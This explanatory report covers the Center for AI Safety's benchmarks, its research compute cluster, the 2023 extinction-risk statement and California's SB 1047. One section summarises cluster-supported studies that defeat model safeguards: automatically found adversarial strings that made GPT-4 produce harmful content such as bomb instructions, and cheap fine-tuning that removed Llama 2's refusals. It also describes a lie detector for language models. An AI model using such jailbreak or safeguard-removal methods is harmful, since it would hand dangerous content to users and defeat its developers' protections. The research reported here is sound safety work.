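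The newer benchmarks cost far more to build than MMLU. Students gathered MMLU's questions by hand from free sources, whereas CAIS and its partners spent over $200,000 on WMDP and offered $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI staff co-authored both, along with MASK and the Remote Labor Index. The company contributed money and a large workforce, but its customers include developers whose models these benchmarks rank, and Hendrycks has ties to it.

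The Center's benchmarks are now intended partly for policymakers. Li and colleagues introduced WMDP by citing White House concerns about AI and weapons. Phan and colleagues wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point, and Mazeika and colleagues hoped to inform decisions about jobs. The share of freelance jobs that AI can do is more useful to a minister than an AUROC because it needs almost no explanation.

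CAIS also keeps more of its material secret so that companies can't train their models on the answers. It withholds 230 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, 500 examples from MASK, and a separate set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This limits what outsiders can check. FutureHouse could audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because those questions were public. But even Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, an independent page that tracks the benchmark, takes its results from the leaderboards that CAIS and Scale AI maintain.

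## What did the compute cluster give academic researchers?

The Center for AI Safety set up a cluster of 256 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and lent it free of charge to researchers outside industry. It did so because, it argues, the expense and trouble of running large models shut many of them out of advanced safety work. Testing a model on a benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam requires only the model's answers, which anyone can buy from the company that runs it. Many other safety experiments require the model itself. To remove dangerous knowledge, for instance, researchers have to read and change the numbers inside a model. Companies don't let customers do that with their best models, so researchers download a model that its developer has released and run it on GPUs, using several if the model is large.

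### What the hardware could do

The cluster ran in Oracle's cloud. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines, called nodes, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Fast links joined the nodes, because when a model is split between machines, its parts have to exchange results constantly. At the stated 1,600 gigabits per second, one node could in principle send another a 70-billion-parameter model in under a second.

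Each A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory. Models usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and needs two GPUs. Training needs about eight times as much memory because the standard method keeps roughly 16 bytes per parameter, including a record of which way to adjust it and how it has changed so far. The table gives the minimum for four sizes of model. Real work needs more, since the text the model is processing also takes up memory.

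| Model size | GPUs to run it | GPUs to train all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (smallest Llama 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 70 billion (largest Llama 2) | 2 | 14 |
| 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) | 5 | 35 |
| 405 billion (largest Llama 3.1) | 11 | 81 |

All of these would fit on 256 GPUs. For anyone who wanted to train a model from nothing, time was the tighter limit. A common estimate of the work involved is:

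Calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and 40% of that is a good rate in practice. At that rate, 256 A100s would take about 30 days to train the model. Meta's figure of 184,320 GPU-hours gives the same result. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters and would have taken the same GPUs about ten months.

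No group could have taken over a shared cluster for that long, so the cluster suited experiments on existing models far better than creating new ones. Adjusting a finished model is much quicker. By the same formula, one node could train the smallest Llama 2 model on another 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels, in a little over an hour.

CAIS spent $2.8 million on the cluster in 2023, according to tax-return data in Grantable. If all 256 GPUs ran all year, it paid about $1.25 per GPU-hour. At that rate, four weeks on a single node would have been worth about $6,700.

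The GPUs did not always run at full speed. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud*, a storage company's account of its work for CAIS, attributes this to slow storage, which left them idle waiting for data. Researchers had also been saving duplicate copies of the same training data. WEKA was advertising its own product, so it had a reason to make the earlier system look bad. But CAIS's documentation also shows an effort to save space, with a default limit of 500 gigabytes per user and shared copies of popular models.

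### Who could use it, and for what

The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* explains that the cluster was meant mainly for professors because it could not serve everyone who might want access. On its website, the center lists the positions of 16 professors whose work it supported. Nine were assistant professors, the most junior of the usual professorial ranks. Their universities included Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and KAIST in South Korea.

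Applicants had to propose a specific project for approval by staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The access rules set no limit on the number of GPUs or hours for an approved project, and the project leader could add up to four collaborators. Access lasted for one or two periods of about four months. Each period ended soon after the submission deadline of a major machine learning conference, and the leader then had to report on the research. CAIS considered the team's earlier output when deciding whether to extend access. Students on training programmes and other early-career researchers could get access to some of the nodes.

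Queueing software called SLURM decided which job ran next. A job's priority rose as it waited, but large jobs and jobs from groups that had recently used a lot of the cluster had lower priority. A group that requested 16 GPUs when four would do could expect a longer wait next time. Jobs needed CAIS's permission to run for more than 48 hours, so a 30-day training run would have needed that permission or at least 15 separate jobs, each picking up where the previous one had stopped. CAIS also warned that reserving GPUs might be impossible just before conference deadlines.

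The research had to concern machine learning safety. CAIS referred applicants to the list of problems that Hendrycks and his co-authors published in 2021, and was particularly interested in language models' resistance to attack and in transparency, the study of what happens inside them. It excluded work that improves general capabilities or makes models safer only by making them more capable. Users who strayed from their approved topic could lose access temporarily or permanently. With these conditions, CAIS applied the strict form of Hendrycks's rule to outside researchers, but only for their work on its GPUs.

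### What the researchers produced

In 2023, the cluster served more than 200 researchers on 63 projects, according to the tax-return data in Grantable. They produced 36 papers that were published or under review. By the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) counted about 350 researchers and 109 papers over the cluster's lifetime, with more than 4,000 citations. It dated 77 of the papers to 2024. Adding the 36 from 2023 gives 113 rather than 109, possibly because CAIS counted some papers both when they were under review and when they were published.

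Several of the papers deal with ways around a model's safeguards. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to make GPT-4 and other systems produce harmful material, such as instructions for building a bomb. Their program used the internal calculations of downloadable models to find strings of characters that made a harmful answer more likely when added to a request. Many of these strings also worked on models that companies kept on their own servers, with their internal calculations private.

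Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that further training could remove a model's safeguards. With a budget of a few hundred dollars, they trained Meta's Llama 2 until it refused less than 1% of harmful instructions. CAIS's 2024 work on lasting safeguards addressed the same weakness.

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a simple lie detector for language models. After a suspected lie, they ask the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the detector predicts from the pattern of answers whether the model lied. The Center for AI Safety describes it as highly accurate and surprisingly general. Unlike MASK, it doesn't need a separate question for each disputed fact.

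Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A, a failure they called the reversal curse. If a model has only read that a certain composer wrote a symphony, it may be unable to name the composer when asked who wrote that symphony. Their paper is harder to classify as safety research, since a company that fixed the problem would have a more capable model, but CAIS's access rules allowed for studies that expose a weakness.

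CAIS's counts also include its own research. MACHIAVELLI is on the list of supported papers, and Hendrycks is an author of several others, so the total of 109 is larger than the number of papers the cluster made possible for outsiders. Citations are an uncertain measure of benefit too, because a few famous papers can account for most of them.

### What would have happened without it

CAIS surveyed the cluster's users about how much their research depended on it, which these counts don't measure. In the survey results in Grantable, 70% said their project would have been impossible "in their current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped up their work significantly. But some of those projects might have been possible at a smaller scale, and the users had a reason to praise a free service they hoped to keep.

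*Cyberinfrastructure value* (2022) reports a survey about XSEDE, a US public programme that gave researchers time on shared supercomputers. Of 700 respondents, 63% said they could not have completed the work at all without XSEDE, and 7% said they could have. These answers have the same bias, but they suggest that many researchers lack an adequate substitute for shared computers.

Some projects probably needed the free cluster much more than others. If the 63 projects in 2023 shared its full capacity equally, each had about 36,000 GPU-hours, which cost CAIS about $44,000. Some professors could have paid that from a grant, but few doctoral students could have. The Llama 2 study needed only a few hundred dollars' worth of computing for its main result, so its team could probably have rented the GPUs. But the published budget may leave out failed attempts, which are easier to afford when GPU-hours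 are free. Comparing the groups that CAIS accepted with similar groups that it turned away would provide better evidence.

### The cluster shrinks

By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had closed its general application form and accepted new outside applications only from researchers with an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that also supported the SafeBench competition. CAIS still listed the cluster's size as 256 GPUs then, but in November 2026 its page on the cluster listed 80. That month *CAIS Field Building*, a list of the center's programmes, still offered researchers free access and did not mention the grant requirement.

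CAIS gave no reason with either change, but money is a likely one. The cluster cost more in 2023 than all the grants to CAIS that Grantable found for 2024, and Open Philanthropy had ended its support. CAIS may also have seen less reason to keep paying for so many A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, because much faster GPUs were available.

With 80 GPUs, researchers can still run every model in the table above, but training all of the largest model would take at least 81. Training the smallest Llama 2 model from scratch would take 97 days instead of 30. The smaller cluster can still support many experiments on existing models, though fewer groups can use it at once.

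Public programmes now offer much more computing power than CAIS ever had. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on computers that companies contribute. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs, about 21 times as many as CAIS's original cluster, and each is faster than an A100.

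A single project on Britain's Isambard-AI could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours in 2026, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. CAIS's original cluster could supply at most 2.24 million GPU-hours a year to all its users combined. The largest Isambard-AI award would be twice the yearly capacity of the 80 GPUs that remained in CAIS's cluster in 2026, and the smallest would be more than the average CAIS project could have used in 2023.

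These programmes do not fully replace the cluster, because safety researchers have to compete with scientists in other fields. The 2026 British call gave priority to subjects such as nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology. The UK government also requires projects to take place in Britain and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. CAIS reserved its cluster for safety research and supported professors in at least five countries.

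### Courses, a textbook and fellowships

CAIS spent another $1.2 million in 2023 to bring people into the field, according to Grantable, and taught 291 students in its technical course on machine learning safety. It also offers $2,000 scholarships to undergraduates and master's students who find a mentor for safety research. In December 2024 it published a textbook for readers without a technical background, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and 240 people took the accompanying online course that year. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* advertises that course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders", along with a separate introduction on Coursera. Enrolment figures do not show how many students later worked on safety. The smaller, more intensive Philosophy Fellowship of 2023 paid for seven months of research. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS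 Philosophy Fellowship 2023* argued that philosophers are used to imprecise concepts and abstract problems without clear answers, which are both common in AI safety. CAIS has since ended the Philosophy Fellowship and now runs a three-month fellowship on how laws and institutions could help society cope with advanced AI.

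## How did the 2023 extinction-risk statement come about, and what did it change?

CAIS organised the Statement on AI Risk and published it on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures on the first day, including those of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within five months, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had quoted the sentence in major speeches.

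### A sentence without demands

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought one sentence could draw broader agreement than a long letter. In his April 2023 *New Scientist* article, *Facing AI extinction* (2023), Krueger described how the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about AI killing everyone, and he asked why more experts weren't speaking up. He later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

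According to its introduction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Suppose ten professors in a department all worry about extinction, but each expects the other nine to laugh. An anonymous survey could show them that the worry is widespread, but a public list would also show them which colleagues they can talk to. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

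He also said the statement proposes no remedy because a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Experts who agree that the danger is serious may disagree about how a catastrophe would happen or how to prevent it, so every extra claim gives some of them a reason not to sign. To use an invented figure, if each claim independently put off 10% of potential signers, a text with one claim would keep 90% of them, a text with ten would keep 35%, and a text with 30 would keep 4%. Real objections overlap, so the actual losses would be smaller, but a longer text would still lose more people.

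This approach left the statement vague. It gives no probability, date or explanation of how AI could cause extinction. One signer might put the chance at 50% and want a ban on advanced AI, while another might put it at 0.1% and want more research grants.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had taken the opposite approach with an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, names Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among its signers. More than 1,000 people signed, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. A chief executive of one of those companies who signed the letter would have been calling for a halt to the company's main project, whereas signing the one-sentence CAIS statement did not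 commit anyone to stop training models.

### Who signed and who didn't

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed too.

CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signers had to reply to a message sent to their work address, and staff investigated entries that still seemed doubtful. The organisers published only signers above a minimum standing, because they thought a more selective list would carry more authority. Some supporters complained that new names were slow to appear. One pointed out that most academics would never work with Hinton and would find it more useful to know who had signed at their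 own university. That is a strong criticism given the aim of creating common knowledge.

More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which CAIS criticised in its 2026 statement, also signed. Other signers included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and several professors at Chinese universities.

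Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign the statement. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He regularly dismissed such warnings as doomism. None of Meta's other leaders signed either, as CAIS noted in its press release.

### What governments did with it

In its newsletter a week after publication, the Center for AI Safety listed signs that policymakers were paying attention. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had shared the statement online and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The newsletter also mentioned a new US research plan that called for work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence, but the White House had released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The White House press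 secretary's tone did change. When reporters asked about the statement, she answered seriously that the country had to mitigate AI's risks, though she didn't mention extinction.

Sunak's response is the best documented, but he too had taken an interest before the statement appeared. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be ‘geographical home of global AI safety’* (2023) quotes him telling a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". He spoke alongside Hassabis, who was already advising the government, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. At least one signer therefore had access to the prime minister that didn't depend on a public statement.

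Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the full statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. She then called for a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She also urged the Parliament to finish the AI Act quickly, but the Commission had proposed that law in 2021, before the statement.

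Sunak quoted the statement on 26 October, a week before the summit. According to the transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning of such dangers. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) reported the statement as though it were Sunak's own view.

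The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported beforehand that Sunak wanted other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed refers to possible catastrophic harm, as he wanted, but not to extinction.

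Leaders used the statement in these speeches, and Sunak gave the developers' warnings as a reason for acting. This is fairly direct evidence that the signatures affected how he argued for his policy, but weaker evidence that they affected the policy itself, since politicians often quote experts to justify what they already plan to do. In the six months before the statement, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter had appeared, Hinton had left Google, and Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation. Any of these could also have led to a summit.

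The statement probably had a narrow effect. It gave politicians a short sentence signed by famous people, so they could raise extinction with less fear of ridicule. Krueger called 2023 "a watershed moment" in his evidence to the Canadian committee, but he also said the world was still not taking the necessary steps and that AI companies had become harder to regulate as they grew more powerful.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

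Many critics objected that the statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 made the same complaint and called talk of existential risk fearmongering. The objection depends on the assumption that attention is limited and that discussing extinction leaves less of it for present problems.

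CAIS replied that governments can deal with both. Its newsletter backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group better known for its work on present harms. One would make developers legally liable for what their systems do, whether that is infringing copyright or helping with chemical weapons. Another would ensure that people can override an AI system's decisions. Price (2024) likewise argued in *Big bang, low bar* that good regulation has to cover short-term and long-term risks together.

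In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the results.

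Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
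| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass that threshold by chance even if every true effect were zero, so they adjusted the *p*-values upwards.

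Only one rating for immediate harm, the impact rating in Study 2, fell as the critics would have expected. The drop narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants compared with Study 2's 3,000. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could also cause immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

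This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. But participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. Legislatures, by contrast, have limited time, and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulatory attention and which experts governments consult.

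*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this institutional version into three steps. Critics have to show that hype and investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the rise drew attention from present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

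### Did the statement serve the companies?

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since investors may want a share of a product powerful enough to end humanity. Other critics suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Altman had supported requiring developers of the largest models to get a government licence, which OpenAI could easily afford but a small competitor might not.

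*Nature*'s editors, whom Price quotes, had nearly the opposite worry, that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A company could want weak regulation at one time and regulation that burdens its rivals at another, but evidence that companies were seeking licences counts against the claim that they were trying to avoid rules altogether.

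The statement contains no proposal for licensing or any other rule. Many of the signers had no AI company to promote, and Hinton had resigned from one. Meta's leaders did not sign, though their company stood to gain from hype as much as its competitors did. The statement is therefore unlikely to have been an industry campaign. The executives who signed could still have acted out of self-interest, since signing committed them to nothing and made them look responsible while they were talking to governments about regulation.

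CAIS's donors also had interests in the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, who signed the statement, had invested in Anthropic, and his foundation, Good Ventures, was giving CAIS millions of dollars at the time. But in 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that CAIS's Action Fund co-sponsored. That fits the suspicion that OpenAI wanted regulation only on its own terms, but not the idea that CAIS was working on OpenAI's behalf.

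### What signatures can and can't show

A list of names also doesn't show how likely extinction is. People who disagree with a statement don't sign it, and CAIS did not publish the number who declined. The field has tens of thousands of researchers, so a few hundred signatures are consistent with a large majority agreeing or disagreeing. Some signers did not mean every part of the statement. The security expert Bruce Schneier later explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

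Price answers that a warning can deserve attention without being proven, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. He compares the signers with the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in 1986. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price argues that with billions of lives at stake, anyone who dismisses the risk needs to be extremely certain, and that the experts who reject it can't be that certain while so many of their colleagues disagree.

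Price acknowledges the objection that people could block almost any technology by citing a tiny chance of a huge disaster. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities are expert opinions, and the *Challenger* engineers knew much more about the seals they had helped design than anyone knows about future AI. His argument doesn't establish how much a government should spend, but it does support taking the risk seriously and studying it, which is about all the statement calls for.

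### Surveys of researchers and the public

Surveys are a better guide than the statement to what researchers think because they include people who would not have signed it. The largest come from AI Impacts, a research group that asks authors at major AI conferences about the future of the field. In 2022, and again in late 2023 after the statement, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. These surveys show no sign that the statement changed researchers' estimates, although it may have made researchers more willing to discuss them.

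Field's survey reached 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least about a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and a simple count of supporters and opponents would not show this overlap. Many respondents also knew little about the arguments. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

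Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The survey is therefore more useful for showing how opinions relate to one another than for estimating how common they are.

The public was worried before the statement. CAIS's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts on 18 possible dangers, from discrimination to extinction. The voters considered the dangers more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and wanted slower AI development.

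Much less is known about what changes people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes research on how people respond to structured arguments about the risk as comparatively scarce. It surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to resemble the general public.

Worry about extinction does not necessarily lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

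## What was SB 1047, and why did it fail?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to plan and test for catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. It would also have let the state sue developers who took too little care. The Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, and both houses of the state legislature passed it by wide margins in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their actual uses were. Large technology companies, investors and prominent Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law by the senator who wrote SB 1047.

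### How the Action Fund became a co-sponsor

Outside groups sponsor many of California's laws. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40% of bills introduced from 1993 to 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills also passed more often than otherwise similar unsponsored ones. The true shares are probably higher, because naming a sponsor is voluntary, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. Some sponsors bring a full draft and others only an idea. In both cases, the legislature's own lawyers prepare the text, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*.

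State senator Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco, began work on SB 1047 before its sponsors were involved. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener became interested through conversations with people in the city who worried about advanced AI. Wiener published an "intent bill", which sets out goals without detailed rules, and looked for groups that could help him fill it in. He contacted the Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action. Calvin said that the three groups put "additional technical meat on the bones", and that Wiener went through the details himself.

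Neither Calvin nor the legislature's staff said publicly which group wrote which clause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes each co-sponsor's reasons for backing the bill. Economic Security California Action wrote about the power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over cloud computing, so it probably pressed for the bill's early rules on fair pricing. The Action Fund wrote about catastrophic risk, which suggests it worked mainly on the safety duties. One of its policy analysts, Thomas Woodside, helped amend the bill in response to feedback, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Woodside had written the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts with Hendrycks in 2022.

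When Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill dealt with "imagined threats", the committee's staff responded by quoting the 2023 statement and pointing to the industry leaders who had signed it. The staff used the signatures more directly than any of the political speeches of 2023 had, because they were trying to settle a disagreement about a particular bill.

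### Which models the bill covered

The final text, California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model". To count as one, a model had to pass two thresholds:

- its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and
- that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

Anyone can test a hypothetical model against the thresholds using the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Suppose a rented GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in practice and costs $3 an hour.

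| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Calculations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 83 million | 25 million |
| Cost of computing | $250 million | $75 million |
| Covered? | Yes | No |

Model A exceeds both thresholds and model B exceeds neither. If the price of a GPU-hour later fell to $1, a company could train an exact copy of model A for $83 million, and the bill would not apply to it even though it would be just as dangerous. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the bill tied the dollar threshold to inflation.

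The bill also dealt with companies that fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further on new data. A company would have created a new covered model, and become responsible for it, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible for the result. For example, the original developer would have been responsible if a start-up fine-tuned its model with only 10²⁵ calculations, even at a cost of $21 million.

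The bill's definition of a "derivative" appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out a copy altered for $2 million. 80,000 Hours told its listeners that the original developer would be responsible in such cases, which was probably the intention.

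The March 2024 version of the bill had no cost threshold, and it also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations. This would have included models that reached the same ability more efficiently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, a fair question because popular benchmarks soon become saturated. The final bill left benchmarks out, which made it easier for a company to know whether the bill applied but meant that an efficient model could fall outside it.

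### What developers would have had to do

The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
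- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Such a harm counted only if a model caused or "materially enabled" it. If a terrorist used a model to look up facts that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, the resulting harm would not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish it, with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and put senior staff in charge of following it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

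The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. This meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a hospital or power company relied on the model.

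From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft of a model, the failure of important controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event made critical harm more likely. The bill would also have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

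Employees could report violations to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner, and the company could not punish them or use contracts to silence them. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. It also covered warnings about dangerous models that were too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

The attorney general would have enforced these rules in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For model A, those limits would be $25 million and $75 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages, or a court order to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

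Much would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A court would ask what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. Under the bill, courts would have had to consider the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Calvin argued that victims of a catastrophe could already sue a careless AI company, and that the bill partly served to remind companies of this.

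One part of the bill, CalCompute, had little to do with catastrophes. It was a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, much like CAIS's own. The committee's staff quoted a newspaper report that Meta was aiming for 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's language research group had 68. Even Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute. But the bill provided no money for it and required only a plan, which would take effect if the legislature later funded it.

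### The amendments of August 2024

The spring version of the bill was stricter. It would have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and review companies' reports. It would also have required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers who could had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and the rest had to adopt safeguards before training. Industry groups called the rule a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist. The committee's staff replied that developers only had to determine whether they could give the assurance, and could still train the model if they could not. But the staff also found several definitions too vague.

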